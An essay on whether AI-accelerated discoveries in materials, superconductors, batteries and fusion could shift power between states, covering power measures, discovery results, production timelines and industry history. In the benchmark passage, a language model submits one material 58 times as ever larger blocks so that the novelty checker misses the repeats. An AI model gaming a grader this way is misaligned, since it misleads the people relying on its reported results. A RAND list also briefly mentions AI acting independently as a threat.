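# Would an AI-accelerated breakthrough in energy or materials science destabilize the balance of power?

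## What it means for a breakthrough to upset the balance of power

Artificial intelligence has begun to speed up research outside computing, including in energy and materials science. Some international relations scholars and at least one large AI company now ask whether a discovery made this way could give one state a lasting advantage over its rivals or make war between them more likely.

A better superconductor is one example of a breakthrough that might upset the balance of power. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but the ones in use today work only when very cold, and the cooling makes them expensive. If a laboratory found a cheap material that superconducts at everyday temperatures, and its home state's main rival needed five more years to get it, the home state could use those years to build lighter motors, better magnetic sensors and power lines that waste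 almost nothing. The sensors matter to navies because, as Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, superconducting sensors can pick up the faint magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, and sensors that need less cooling would be easier to deploy at sea. Russia and three NATO countries count on their missile-carrying submarines being hard to find, so a material useful for power grids might also affect whether a state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

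Nobody has such a material. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that generative AI showed promise in the search for high-temperature superconductors, but they knew of no confirmed breakthrough. If the first state did have one, three questions would need separate answers: whether it would be stronger at the end of the five years, and by how much; whether it would still be stronger in year ten, when its rival has the material too; and what the rival might do in year two, on learning what is coming.

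### Strength, and how to measure it

The balance of power is the distribution of economic and military strength among states, above all the strongest ones. Some writers use the phrase for an equal distribution, or for the policy of keeping any one state from dominating, but a breakthrough can change the distribution whether or not it was equal before. Although strength here is relative, a technology that raises every state's output by the same percentage can still change the balance, depending on how relative strength is measured.

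Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual starting point for measuring power, since a state can, given time, turn output into almost anything, including tanks. But a population has to eat first, so Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, subtract what it needs for subsistence and call the remainder surplus domestic product. If two states each produce $1 trillion a year, one with 100 million people and the other with 900 million, and subsistence takes $1,000 per person, the less populous state has a surplus of $900 billion and the more populous one has $100 billion. A technology that raises both states' output by a tenth would leave their GDPs equal but cut the less populous state's advantage in surplus from nine to one to five to one, because the same extra $100 billion doubles the more populous state's surplus and adds only a ninth to its rival's.

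Neither figure measures how many ships and shells the country could produce in the second year of a war. That depends on industrial capacity, including steel mills, shipyards, chip plants and the people who can run them. The Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists have long used to study war, averages a state's share of the world total in six quantities: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. It would reflect an energy breakthrough rather badly, because a state that stopped losing power on its grid and did the same work with less fuel would consume less energy, and its score would fall.

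The forces a state already has matter most in a short war, but their strength is hard to capture in a total. A submarine fleet that nobody can find loses much of its value once a rival learns to find it, even though the number of ships and the budget stay the same.

### Two meanings of "destabilize"

Writers on this subject use "destabilize" in two senses, often without noting the difference. Pruet and colleagues use it to mean a shift in relative strength. They describe a slow "destabilization of alliance and power structures" caused by the Haber-Bosch process, the German method of making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which reduced the need for natural saltpeter in explosives. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the other sense. Its editors explain in a footnote that "stability" and "instability" generally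 refer to conflict between states.

Relative power can shift quickly without war. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the relative power of the United States rose faster than any invention could plausibly have raised it, and no great power fought over the change.

The risk of war can also rise when no country's strength has changed. The political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues in the case of AI that leaders' beliefs about a rival's technology can lead them to launch a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, even if the technology would never have worked. False beliefs about a breakthrough can be corrected quickly when the research is public. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced a room-temperature superconductor, LK-99, and within weeks laboratories in several countries had made samples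 and found that it was not one. If the claim had come from a secret programme and the only outsiders to see it had been a foreign intelligence service, the false alarm might have lasted for years.

### Technologies of different kinds

History offers plenty of past leads to compare with a future one, but the technologies were not all of one sort. Economists set apart a class that they call general-purpose technologies, and Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, two scholars of AI and international politics, draw on that work to ask how such technologies change armies. A general-purpose technology meets three criteria:

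- It has great scope for continual improvement.
- It becomes pervasive, which requires both a wide range of users and a wide variety of uses. A screw has the range, since nearly every industry fastens things together, but it lacks the variety.
- It has strong complementarities with other technologies, so that most of the benefit comes from what people invent or rebuild around it. Factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

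Steam meets all three criteria, and so do semiconductors, the materials from which engineers make computer chips. Radar improved enormously, and pilots, sailors and weather forecasters came to rely on it, but it doesn't meet all three because it does essentially one thing, which is to locate objects by their radio echoes. Synthetic nitrogen went into fertilizer and explosives, so it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Ding and Dafoe warn against confusing the two categories, because every general-purpose technology is dual-use but most dual-use technologies have too few applications to be general-purpose. The atomic bomb is a weapon and belongs in a separate category.

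Whether a breakthrough is a narrow invention or a general-purpose technology affects how fast military strength shifts and who gains. A narrow invention can change one military contest as soon as enough units have it. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change armies slowly, over decades, and favour the state with the stronger civilian industry behind its forces, regardless of which state used them first. In their example, Russia's navy pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Britain got far more military use out of electricity. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

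It is hard to say in advance which breakthroughs in energy and materials science would count as general-purpose technologies. A cheap superconductor might well qualify, given how many machines contain a magnet or a wire. A better battery would have many users but only one use, so it is closer to the screw than to a general-purpose technology. Cheap fusion power is harder to classify because it would lower the price of electricity, an old general-purpose technology that every industrial state already has.

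### From discovery to reaction

Between a result in a laboratory and a changed balance of power lie several links, and each can fail separately.

The chain starts with **discovery**, where the argument for AI is largely that it could make attempts cheaper. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) puts the cost of pursuing one long shot at perhaps a million dollars, so ten thousand of them would cost ten billion, which almost nobody will pay. If an AI system could make an attempt for $1,000 with a hundredth of a good human team's chance of success, it would need a hundred times as many attempts per success, but each success would still cost a tenth as much. This holds only where testing is also cheap. A computer can propose a superconductor for very little money, but somebody then has to make the sample and measure it.

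The next stage is **production**. Making a working speck of material is much easier than making thousands of kilometres of cable at a price a utility will pay. The state then has to turn what it produces into a **gain in strength**, by any of the measures above, while its rivals work on **imitation**.

A lead is how long one state has a working technology before its rival does. A durable advantage is a gain in relative power that remains after the rival acquires the same technology. The superconductor example assumes a five-year lead, but that does not guarantee a durable advantage. If the two economies start out equal and the material adds one percentage point a year to the leader's growth, the leader's economy will be about 5 percent larger after five years. If the two then grow at the same rate, the gap persists and the advantage is durable, though small. If the rival gets its own burst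 of growth when it acquires the material, the gap closes. The leader might also do better, for instance by using the five years to capture an industry that the rival can never win back.

The last link is **reaction**, meaning what rivals do about the gain, up to and including the use of force. It comes last logically but can happen earlier, because a government can react to a discovery that has not reached a factory, or to a rumour of one. The two meanings of "destabilize" therefore depend on the chain differently. A lasting shift in strength requires every earlier link to favour the leader, while a rival's belief that they will can be enough to cause a war.

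### Who raises the question

The best-known statement of the worry comes from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five "hard national security problems" that artificial general intelligence might pose, meaning AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented the list to a subcommittee of the US Senate the following month:

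- **Wonder weapons.** A decisive capability might appear suddenly and give the state that has it first a significant advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack good enough to disable the victim's ability to strike back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AI might change the instruments of national power more broadly, for instance by favouring those who search over those who hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
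- **Empowered nonexperts.** AI might coach people without training through the making of dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** An AI system might act with enough independence to become a threat itself.
- **Instability.** The race for the technology might bring on a conflict, whatever the technology turns out to do.

A breakthrough in energy or materials could cause the first two kinds of trouble. Submarine detection would come close to being a wonder weapon, and a much cheaper energy supply would be a systemic shift. Drawing on the history of military innovation, Mitre cautions that being able to adopt a technology seems to matter more in such a shift than being the first to achieve it. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks neither problem is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attack.

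Pruet and colleagues come closer to the physical sciences. They interviewed senior figures in national security and listed advances that might unsettle deterrence, including radar-absorbing coatings and batteries that let unmanned craft operate for longer. In a hypothetical example, they suppose that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, while navies would still be taking delivery of submarines whose designers had assumed that rate.

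Their interviewees pictured different kinds of upset. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, imagined a single winner, saying that a state that quietly puts fusion power on the grid, or develops a $500 electric car, "can own the economy of the world". Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, imagined new inventions appearing in many places at once, which would change the balance of power by spreading strength more widely.

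### What people expect

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, two of which disagree about whether advanced AI would upset the balance of power. The third expects humanity to lose control of AI, in which case the balance between states would hardly matter. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" think the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over the others. In their view, AI would help improve AI, widening any lead, and the leader could use it to develop new weapons and vastly increase production. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that, if AI progress became explosive, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies might be able to turn superiority in AI into a "durable advantage".

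The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks, perhaps most, without producing military technology that lets one state prevail over the rest. On this view, economic and scientific gains could be very large, but international politics would continue much as before.

Evidence against durable leads comes from the AI race itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that although the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and drew $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, it did not open a lasting gap in what the models could do. The dominance camp can reply that AI had not yet begun improving itself and that the gap would widen only after it did, a claim that earlier evidence cannot settle.

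The disagreement about states rests on another about whether AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues cite the ambition of Microsoft's chief executive to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also cite a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that science could slow down if AI lets researchers make good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers may then hold on to those theories for longer.

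Both camps argue mainly about leads in AI, and a lead in a technology that AI helped to discover may behave differently. A rival can download a published AI model in an afternoon. If the breakthrough is a new kind of wire, a rival can buy a sample and examine it under a microscope, but it would still need a factory to make the wire.

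## What AI has done in energy and materials research

AI has made it easy to propose a new material and predict how it would behave. Making and measuring one in a laboratory still takes hours to weeks, and when laboratories try to produce compounds from the large databases of predictions, they usually get something else. Published work so far has yielded many candidates and a small number of compounds that laboratories have made, but no material that would by itself make a state stronger.

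### From a computed crystal to a measured one

The search for a new material usually starts from a crystal structure, which describes how atoms are arranged in a pattern that repeats through a solid. Researchers used to get candidates by taking a known crystal and swapping one element for a chemically similar one. Generative models now create structures from scratch. MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in *Nature* in January 2025, starts with atoms in random places and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible crystal. A user can ask it for a crystal with a chosen property, such as stiffness. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) describes an open database, Alexandria, that holds more than 400 million candidates.

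Another kind of model estimates how each candidate would behave. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe ElementsClaw, a system they built to look for superconductors. It screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one graphics chip for 28 hours. Renting a chip for that long would cost roughly $100.

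Researchers next check candidates with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of the electrons in a solid. One calculation can take a computing cluster minutes or hours, so they run it only on candidates that score well in the faster models. They mainly want to know whether the crystal would be stable, so they compare its energy with that of every mixture of other compounds that the same atoms could form. Chemists call the set of lowest-energy combinations the convex hull. A compound on the hull has no lower-energy mixture to decompose into, while one far above it will tend to decompose. But errors in DFT energies are typically tens of thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, as Pires and colleagues point out, and most stable compounds are stable by about that margin. The check therefore passes some compounds that will not form and rejects some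 that would.

A structure that passes screening still comes without instructions for making it. For barium titanate, a ceramic used in capacitors, Pires and colleagues checked 23.4 million pairs of ingredients that contain the right elements. In theory, 688,006 of the pairs would put all the barium and titanium into the product, but only 284 of those would leave a by-product that a laboratory could remove. Six would leave no by-product. Chemists already knew four of the six, and one of the other two rested on an error in the database. Ranking recipes by the energy they release did worse than chance at recovering the ingredients that chemists choose, because the most energetic reactions involve materials that nobody handles in air.

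Most of the time and money goes into making the compound. For metals, a laboratory can weigh out the elements, melt them together with an electric arc and then bake the result, often for a week at 1,000 °C. Depositing a thin film of the kind chipmakers need takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars a run, according to *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark from Discovered Materials, a company that searches for semiconductor materials. Researchers then fire X-rays at the sample, and the scattering pattern shows how the atoms are arranged.

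When chemists try to make a predicted compound, the atoms very often arrange themselves differently from the prediction. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that the big databases list as stable or nearly so. Only three formed a new compound in a predicted structure. In ten others, two or more elements were scattered at random over positions that the calculation had assigned to one element each. Eleven separated into mixtures of other substances, and the remaining ten were mostly known compounds or samples that the team could not identify. All three new compounds contain platinum, so bulk uses are unlikely.

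Other groups' success rates have been both much higher and much lower than that one in eleven. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a group that stayed within a single well-understood family of three-element compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted, all previously unreported. A group that worked on sulfides and selenides made none of its 15. Prediction seems to work best where chemists' own intuition is already good, which is discouraging for anyone hoping for a material unlike any known one. Filters that need little computation could help. A model that uses only the chemical formula had given each of the three new compounds about a one-in-five chance of disorder, and most of the ten that turned out disordered a chance above one in two.

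### GNoME, the A-Lab and their critics

The best-known claims date from November 2023, when Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. DeepMind compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The public list has since grown. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) counts 554,054 entries and examines how the choice of quantum-mechanical approximation changes which of them count as stable.

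Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements too rare to build anything from. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 published GNoME entries with the compounds that laboratories have recorded since 1980. Only 3.6 percent used a combination of elements found in any of those compounds, but 76.8 percent combined their elements in the same proportions as one of them. The 5,000 are a curated selection, so the full list may look different.

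It is unclear how many of GNoME's predicted crystals can be made. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a model trained to recognise makeable structures, which classified 347,833 of the predictions as makeable. It then searched the main database of measured crystals and found that laboratories had recently made seventeen of these. The number is low partly because few people have tried to make them. *Beyond Structure* (2026) gives an older figure, that chemists had made about 2 percent of more than 50,000 computed phases, which is low partly for the same reason.

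The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was supposed to close this gap. Its robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the results, while software chooses the recipes and interprets the patterns. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, published in the same issue of *Nature* as GNoME. The laboratory had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and, as Chemistry World reported, the team counted 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Outside chemists reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds the team had reported, and most of the others had already appeared in the literature.

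The A-Lab's team partly conceded the point in an *Author Correction*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and lowered the count to 36 of 57 targets after checking the patterns by hand. The A-Lab made many compounds quickly with little human help, which is useful, but this is poor evidence that AI finds materials nobody has seen. MatterGen had the same problem. Its developers asked it for a compound with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of its suggestions and measured 169, a respectable result. But the compound was a disordered form of TaCr2O6, which chemists had first made in 1971, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues.

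### Superconductors

Superconductors are a fairer test because researchers can measure their most important property, the critical temperature below which they superconduct. The niobium-titanium alloy in hospital scanners superconducts below about 9 kelvin (K), while liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K and room temperature is about 293 K.

In December 2025 a team from Rice University in Texas, Aalto University in Finland and several other institutions reported two new superconductors from a machine-learning search. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues, 2025) reports measured critical temperatures of 0.81 K for YRu3B2 and 0.95 K for LuRu3B2, below the predicted 3.37 K and 1.88 K. The search had originally passed over LuRu3B2 because its calculated vibrations suggested that the crystal might be unstable. That same month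 a group in Gdańsk and Princeton reported making YRu3B2 separately and measured 0.63 K (Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues, 2025, *YRu3B2*). Like the first team, they were following up a published prediction. When predictions are public, the first laboratory to make a material can have almost no lead over the next.

ElementsClaw did better, and on a larger scale. It picked 68,000 likely superconductors out of its 2.4 million crystals, while the standard database of known superconductors lists only about 2,000 with ordered structures. Li and colleagues made eight compositions, six of which superconducted. They present four of the six as their main discoveries, the best of which superconducts at up to 6.5 K. One of the eight was a control that the system had judged unstable, and it separated in the furnace as expected. The eighth had a high predicted transition temperature and formed as planned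 but hardly superconducted, probably because its vanadium atoms are magnetic and the training data left out magnetic effects.

The success rate of six out of seven is weak evidence about the 68,000, because the team chose only one of its eight compositions from that list. The rest came from earlier stages of the project. The one from the list, Zr3ScRe8, had a predicted transition temperature above 9 K and a measured one of 6.5 K. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their system learned from DFT calculations, which handle some families of superconductor badly, including the copper oxides. The screening is therefore unreliable for copper oxides, which superconduct at higher temperatures than any other material at ordinary pressure, up to about 135 K.

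Calculations have led to bigger discoveries in this field before. Albu Mustaf and colleagues note that theorists predicted superconductivity in hydrogen-rich compounds before anyone had made them, and those compounds now hold the temperature record, though only under very high pressure. A machine-learning search could find a comparable superconductor that works at ordinary pressure, but as of December 2026 no published search had come close.

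### Batteries, chips and robot chemists

Battery researchers have also used AI to narrow large pools of candidates. The International Energy Agency's commentary *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024) describes a search by Microsoft and a US government laboratory that started with 32.5 million possible solid electrolytes, the material that carries lithium between a battery's electrodes, and ended with 23 that had the right characteristics. The team then made some in which sodium replaces part of the lithium. Swedish scientists narrowed 45 million cathode molecules to about 4,600. The British company Materials Nexus announced in June 2024 that its AI had helped it design and make a permanent magnet without rare earths in three months. A good magnet of this kind would matter strategically because China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets. But the claim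 is the company's own, and the magnet would have to match neodymium magnets in strength to replace them.

By 2026 general-purpose language models had taken over some of the work of turning computer predictions into laboratory experiments. Pires and colleagues connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to their database, prediction models and recipe calculator, and asked for a solar-cell material that was non-toxic, made of common elements and never tried in a cell. Its first choice, SrSnS2, looked good until the recipe calculator showed that the best reaction would release almost no energy, so the product would probably be disordered. The model then rejected it and moved on to Sr2ZnP2, which chemists had made once, in 2011. The search took 4 minutes and 20 seconds. Given only web search, the same model suggested materials already discussed in the literature. Each test was run only once,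 and nobody had yet built the solar cell.

Discovered Materials found much less skill at writing recipes. The company asked seven language models for materials that insulate against electricity but carry heat away, which would help chipmakers stack chips. The models produced more than 500 candidates that calculations predicted to be stable, but the company's graders thought only one had a plausible recipe. They judged 96 percent of the recipes in Claude Opus 5's 222 submissions critically flawed. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it as ever larger repeating blocks, and the software that checked for novelty missed the repeats. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and recipe writing may improve quickly.

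Robot laboratories have also advanced. In June 2026, North Carolina State University announced a system that searches through hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions without help (*Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, 2026). At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an AI called AutoLabs turns a researcher's goal into instructions for a robot and checks its own work for errors, but an expert still needs to review the result (Rock-Torcivia, *Inside AutoLabs*, 2026). Even mundane errors can matter. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a pipette that sometimes delivers 188 microlitres when the software has ordered 200. If the reaction fails at the smaller volume and nobody weighs the liquid, the software will learn something false about the chemistry.

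### Steering a fusion plasma

AI has had a different sort of success in fusion research, where the task is to control a machine. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of hydrogen gas hotter than the centre of the Sun. At that temperature the gas is a plasma, with electrons separated from their atoms, and it constantly stretches and drifts. A control system has to adjust the voltages on the magnet coils thousands of times a second to keep the plasma off the walls. Engineers traditionally designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and had to redo much of that work for each new shape.

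In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published an alternative: a single neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the network gets a score for each attempt. Training took place entirely in a simulator, where failed attempts couldn't damage a machine. The network then controlled the center's real tokamak, TCV, adjusting all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and at one point kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The pulses lasted a couple of seconds at most.

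In 2024, Princeton researchers worked on the harder problem of preventing tears in a plasma's magnetic field, at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. At high pressure the field can tear and reconnect, letting heat escape and sometimes ending the pulse. Their model forecast this tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and a controller used the forecast to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape in time to avoid it. In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak that it expects to produce more fusion power than is used to heat the plasma.

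These gains matter because a plant that loses its plasma without warning can damage itself and cannot sell steady power. They also came faster than the gains in materials, probably because researchers could test a controller millions of times in a simulator and then confirm it with pulses a few seconds long. No simulator is good enough to do the same for materials made by heating powders in a furnace. Besides plasma control, a fusion power plant needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to breed its own fuel.

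### What happened to the evidence on productivity

For a few months there seemed to be excellent evidence that AI speeds up materials research as a whole. In November 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a study of 1,018 scientists in a large American company's research laboratory. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its teams in random order, which would have let the student isolate the tool's effect. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Newspapers covered it widely, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

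In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research brought doubts about the study to Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. The university reviewed the study confidentially and announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server and the journal considering the paper to withdraw it, and said that the student was no longer at MIT. It did not publish its findings, citing student privacy. The 44 percent figure is not reliable evidence, though it still turns up in arguments about AI and growth.

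The remaining evidence is weaker. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) states that the tools for automating synthesis "have not considerably changed the overall rate" of materials discovery, while predictions outpace experiments by orders of magnitude. This is the judgement of people in the field and is not based on a controlled comparison. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues, analysed about 41 million papers from science in general. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics that science covered shrank by about 5 percent. Energetic researchers may be quicker to take up new tools, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on a given scientist, and paper counts do not measure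 how many working materials were produced.

### Why mathematics went faster

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where computers can check its work. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Earlier that year, as Pires and colleagues note, teams of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of an argument, can reject a bad proof within minutes and at almost no cost, so an AI system can fail thousands of times and keep only the attempt that works. Materials research has no such program. Verifying that a compound is stable takes at least a DFT calculation, and verifying that anyone can make it takes a laboratory.

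ElementsClaw's search took little more than a day to produce its list of 68,000 candidates. The A-Lab used about six experiments per target in its 17-day run. At that rate, and at 21 experiments a day, one such laboratory would need more than fifty years to test the whole list. The A-Lab itself could not handle most of these metals, because it makes ceramic powders. A state that wanted the answer within a year would need more than fifty robot laboratories and people to maintain them. Access to the best AI model would hardly shorten the wait unless the model became so good at choosing candidates that it needed only a few hundred tries.

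The gap might also narrow if computed predictions became accurate enough to replace most experiments. Better approximations already exist, but they take much more computing time, and they would have to predict disorder and magnetism accurately as well as energy.

### What governments want from it

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to combine AI with American supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* document lists challenges that more than fifteen federal agencies then drew up. One is to build AI-driven autonomous laboratories around the national laboratories' existing facilities. Others set numerical targets, such as building nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. For fusion, the plan is to build a shared platform that simulates the whole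 plant as well as the plasma.

The same list includes military work, with entries for the design of weapon components and for "Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence", which means materials for nuclear forces. Qualification is the testing that proves a part will perform as specified. It is slow and expensive, and for a nuclear weapon it has to be done without a nuclear test. A modest AI contribution to qualification could be worth more to a government than another thousand candidate crystals.

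China has similar aims. In March 2023, its Ministry of Science and Technology and its national science foundation started an "AI for Science" programme that included new materials among its fields. In August 2025, the State Council put science and technology first among the six areas of its "AI Plus" plan. Researchers at Renmin University, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research arm of Alibaba developed ElementsClaw and published the full set of screened superconductors online, where American laboratories can use it as easily as Chinese ones.

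Both governments want products, and finding a material is a small part of making one. The IEA estimates that the computer search is less than half of the innovation task, which also includes prototypes and mass manufacturing. Bringing a discovery to market takes many years or decades, and the Department of Energy hopes AI can cut that to between a few months and a few years.

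## From a discovery to large-scale production

The country that discovers a new material often does not end up making it, and large-scale production can take a long time to start. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimates that many materials take 30 years or more to reach their first industrial use. That estimate comes from comparing materials by heat resistance, and parts that must work at high temperatures are especially slow to test. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the development cycle for advanced materials at 10 to 20 years. In 2011, the US government set out to cut that by more than half.

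### The steps and how long they take

*Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), a framework from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into design, development, manufacturing and deployment. The design stage ends once a team has picked a candidate material, so AI screening falls almost entirely within that stage.

Development mostly means making more of the material. A battery researcher can mix a few grams of electrode paste and coat a strip of foil by hand. A factory coats foil at tens of metres a minute and has to control humidity, viscosity, drying and the order in which ingredients are added, as *Advanced lithium-ion battery process manufacturing equipment for gigafactories* explains. Companies usually find the problems by building a pilot plant, a small production line that often takes two or three years to build and debug.

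Much of the debugging concerns yield, the share of output that is good enough to sell. If a product takes 20 steps to make and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, 82 percent of the units come out good. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, only 36 percent do. The Swedish company Northvolt raised about $15 billion to make batteries in Europe and had large orders from carmakers, but in 2023 its main factory produced less than 1 percent of its planned capacity. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order the next year, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

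A full-size plant also needs suppliers. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* counts dozens of suppliers for a battery, and estimates that some plants take several years to go from first spending to first production. That estimate assumes a mature technology and a company that knows how to use it.

Where failure is dangerous, qualification can take longer than all of this. Metal under load at high temperature slowly stretches, or creeps, and a reactor part may have to resist creep for decades, so testers hang weights on hot samples and wait. Even a familiar metal must be tested again if the way of making it changes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Report on Capability Expansion towards the Development of an Accelerated Creep Test* (2023) describes such work on 316H stainless steel, because engineers want to print reactor parts from it with a laser. Most certification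 also requires a stable manufacturing process, according to NIST, so a company can't finish the slow tests while it is still changing the process.

### Learning curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. Many other products have since followed the same pattern:

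unit cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here the first cost is the cost of making the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b), so a learning rate of 20 percent means b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the thirty-second, after five doublings, $328, about a third of the first. The IEA projects a learning rate of 15 percent for electric-car batteries. At that rate, the same fall takes nearly seven doublings.

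In this formula, a producer's cost depends on how much it has made, not on when it started, so a latecomer can overtake an earlier producer. Suppose an inventor state has a five-year lead and makes 10 units a year. A rival then starts making 100 a year, with the same first-unit cost and learning rate, and neither learns from the other. The rival matches the inventor's cumulative output, and therefore its cost, in about seven months. Five years after starting, the rival has made 500 units to the inventor's 100, and its costs are 40 percent lower. The rival needs somebody willing to pay for the expensive early units and enough buyers for the rest.

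The formula describes past data, and learning explains only part of the link between higher output and lower cost. Large factories produce each unit more cheaply regardless of what their workers have learned, and people buy more of a product because it has become cheap. Learning also spreads to competitors, since engineers change jobs and machine makers sell to everyone. This helps whoever is behind, so a real gap would probably be smaller than 40 percent.

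### Three industries that moved

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and American companies still led production around 1980. Japan overtook them by the end of the 1990s, helped by subsidies for rooftop panels. After 2000, Germany created a mass market by guaranteeing solar owners a high price for their electricity, and Chinese companies built factories to supply it. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia under the solar researcher Martin Green, founded Suntech in Wuxi in 2001. In the 1980s, Green's laboratory had developed the cell design that would dominate sales around 2020. Suntech and its competitors bought much of their machinery from European and American makers, borrowed with the help of local governments, and built on a scale that nobody else attempted. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and over 95 percent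 of the silicon wafers inside them.

Leadership in **lithium-ion batteries** has shifted twice. *Brief History of Early Lithium-Battery Development* dates the fundamental work to the 1970s and the first commercial cell to 1991, which it describes as a rather short interval. Researchers at Exxon in the United States, at Oxford and at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei did the decisive work, and Sony sold the first cells. Japan dominated the industry until South Korea caught up around 2011. China then subsidised electric cars, and for several years it in effect reserved the subsidy for cars with batteries from approved suppliers, nearly all of them Chinese. Chinese companies also chose lithium iron phosphate, a cheap electrode material that a Texas laboratory had described in the 1990s. China now makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells and nearly all of those that use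 iron phosphate.

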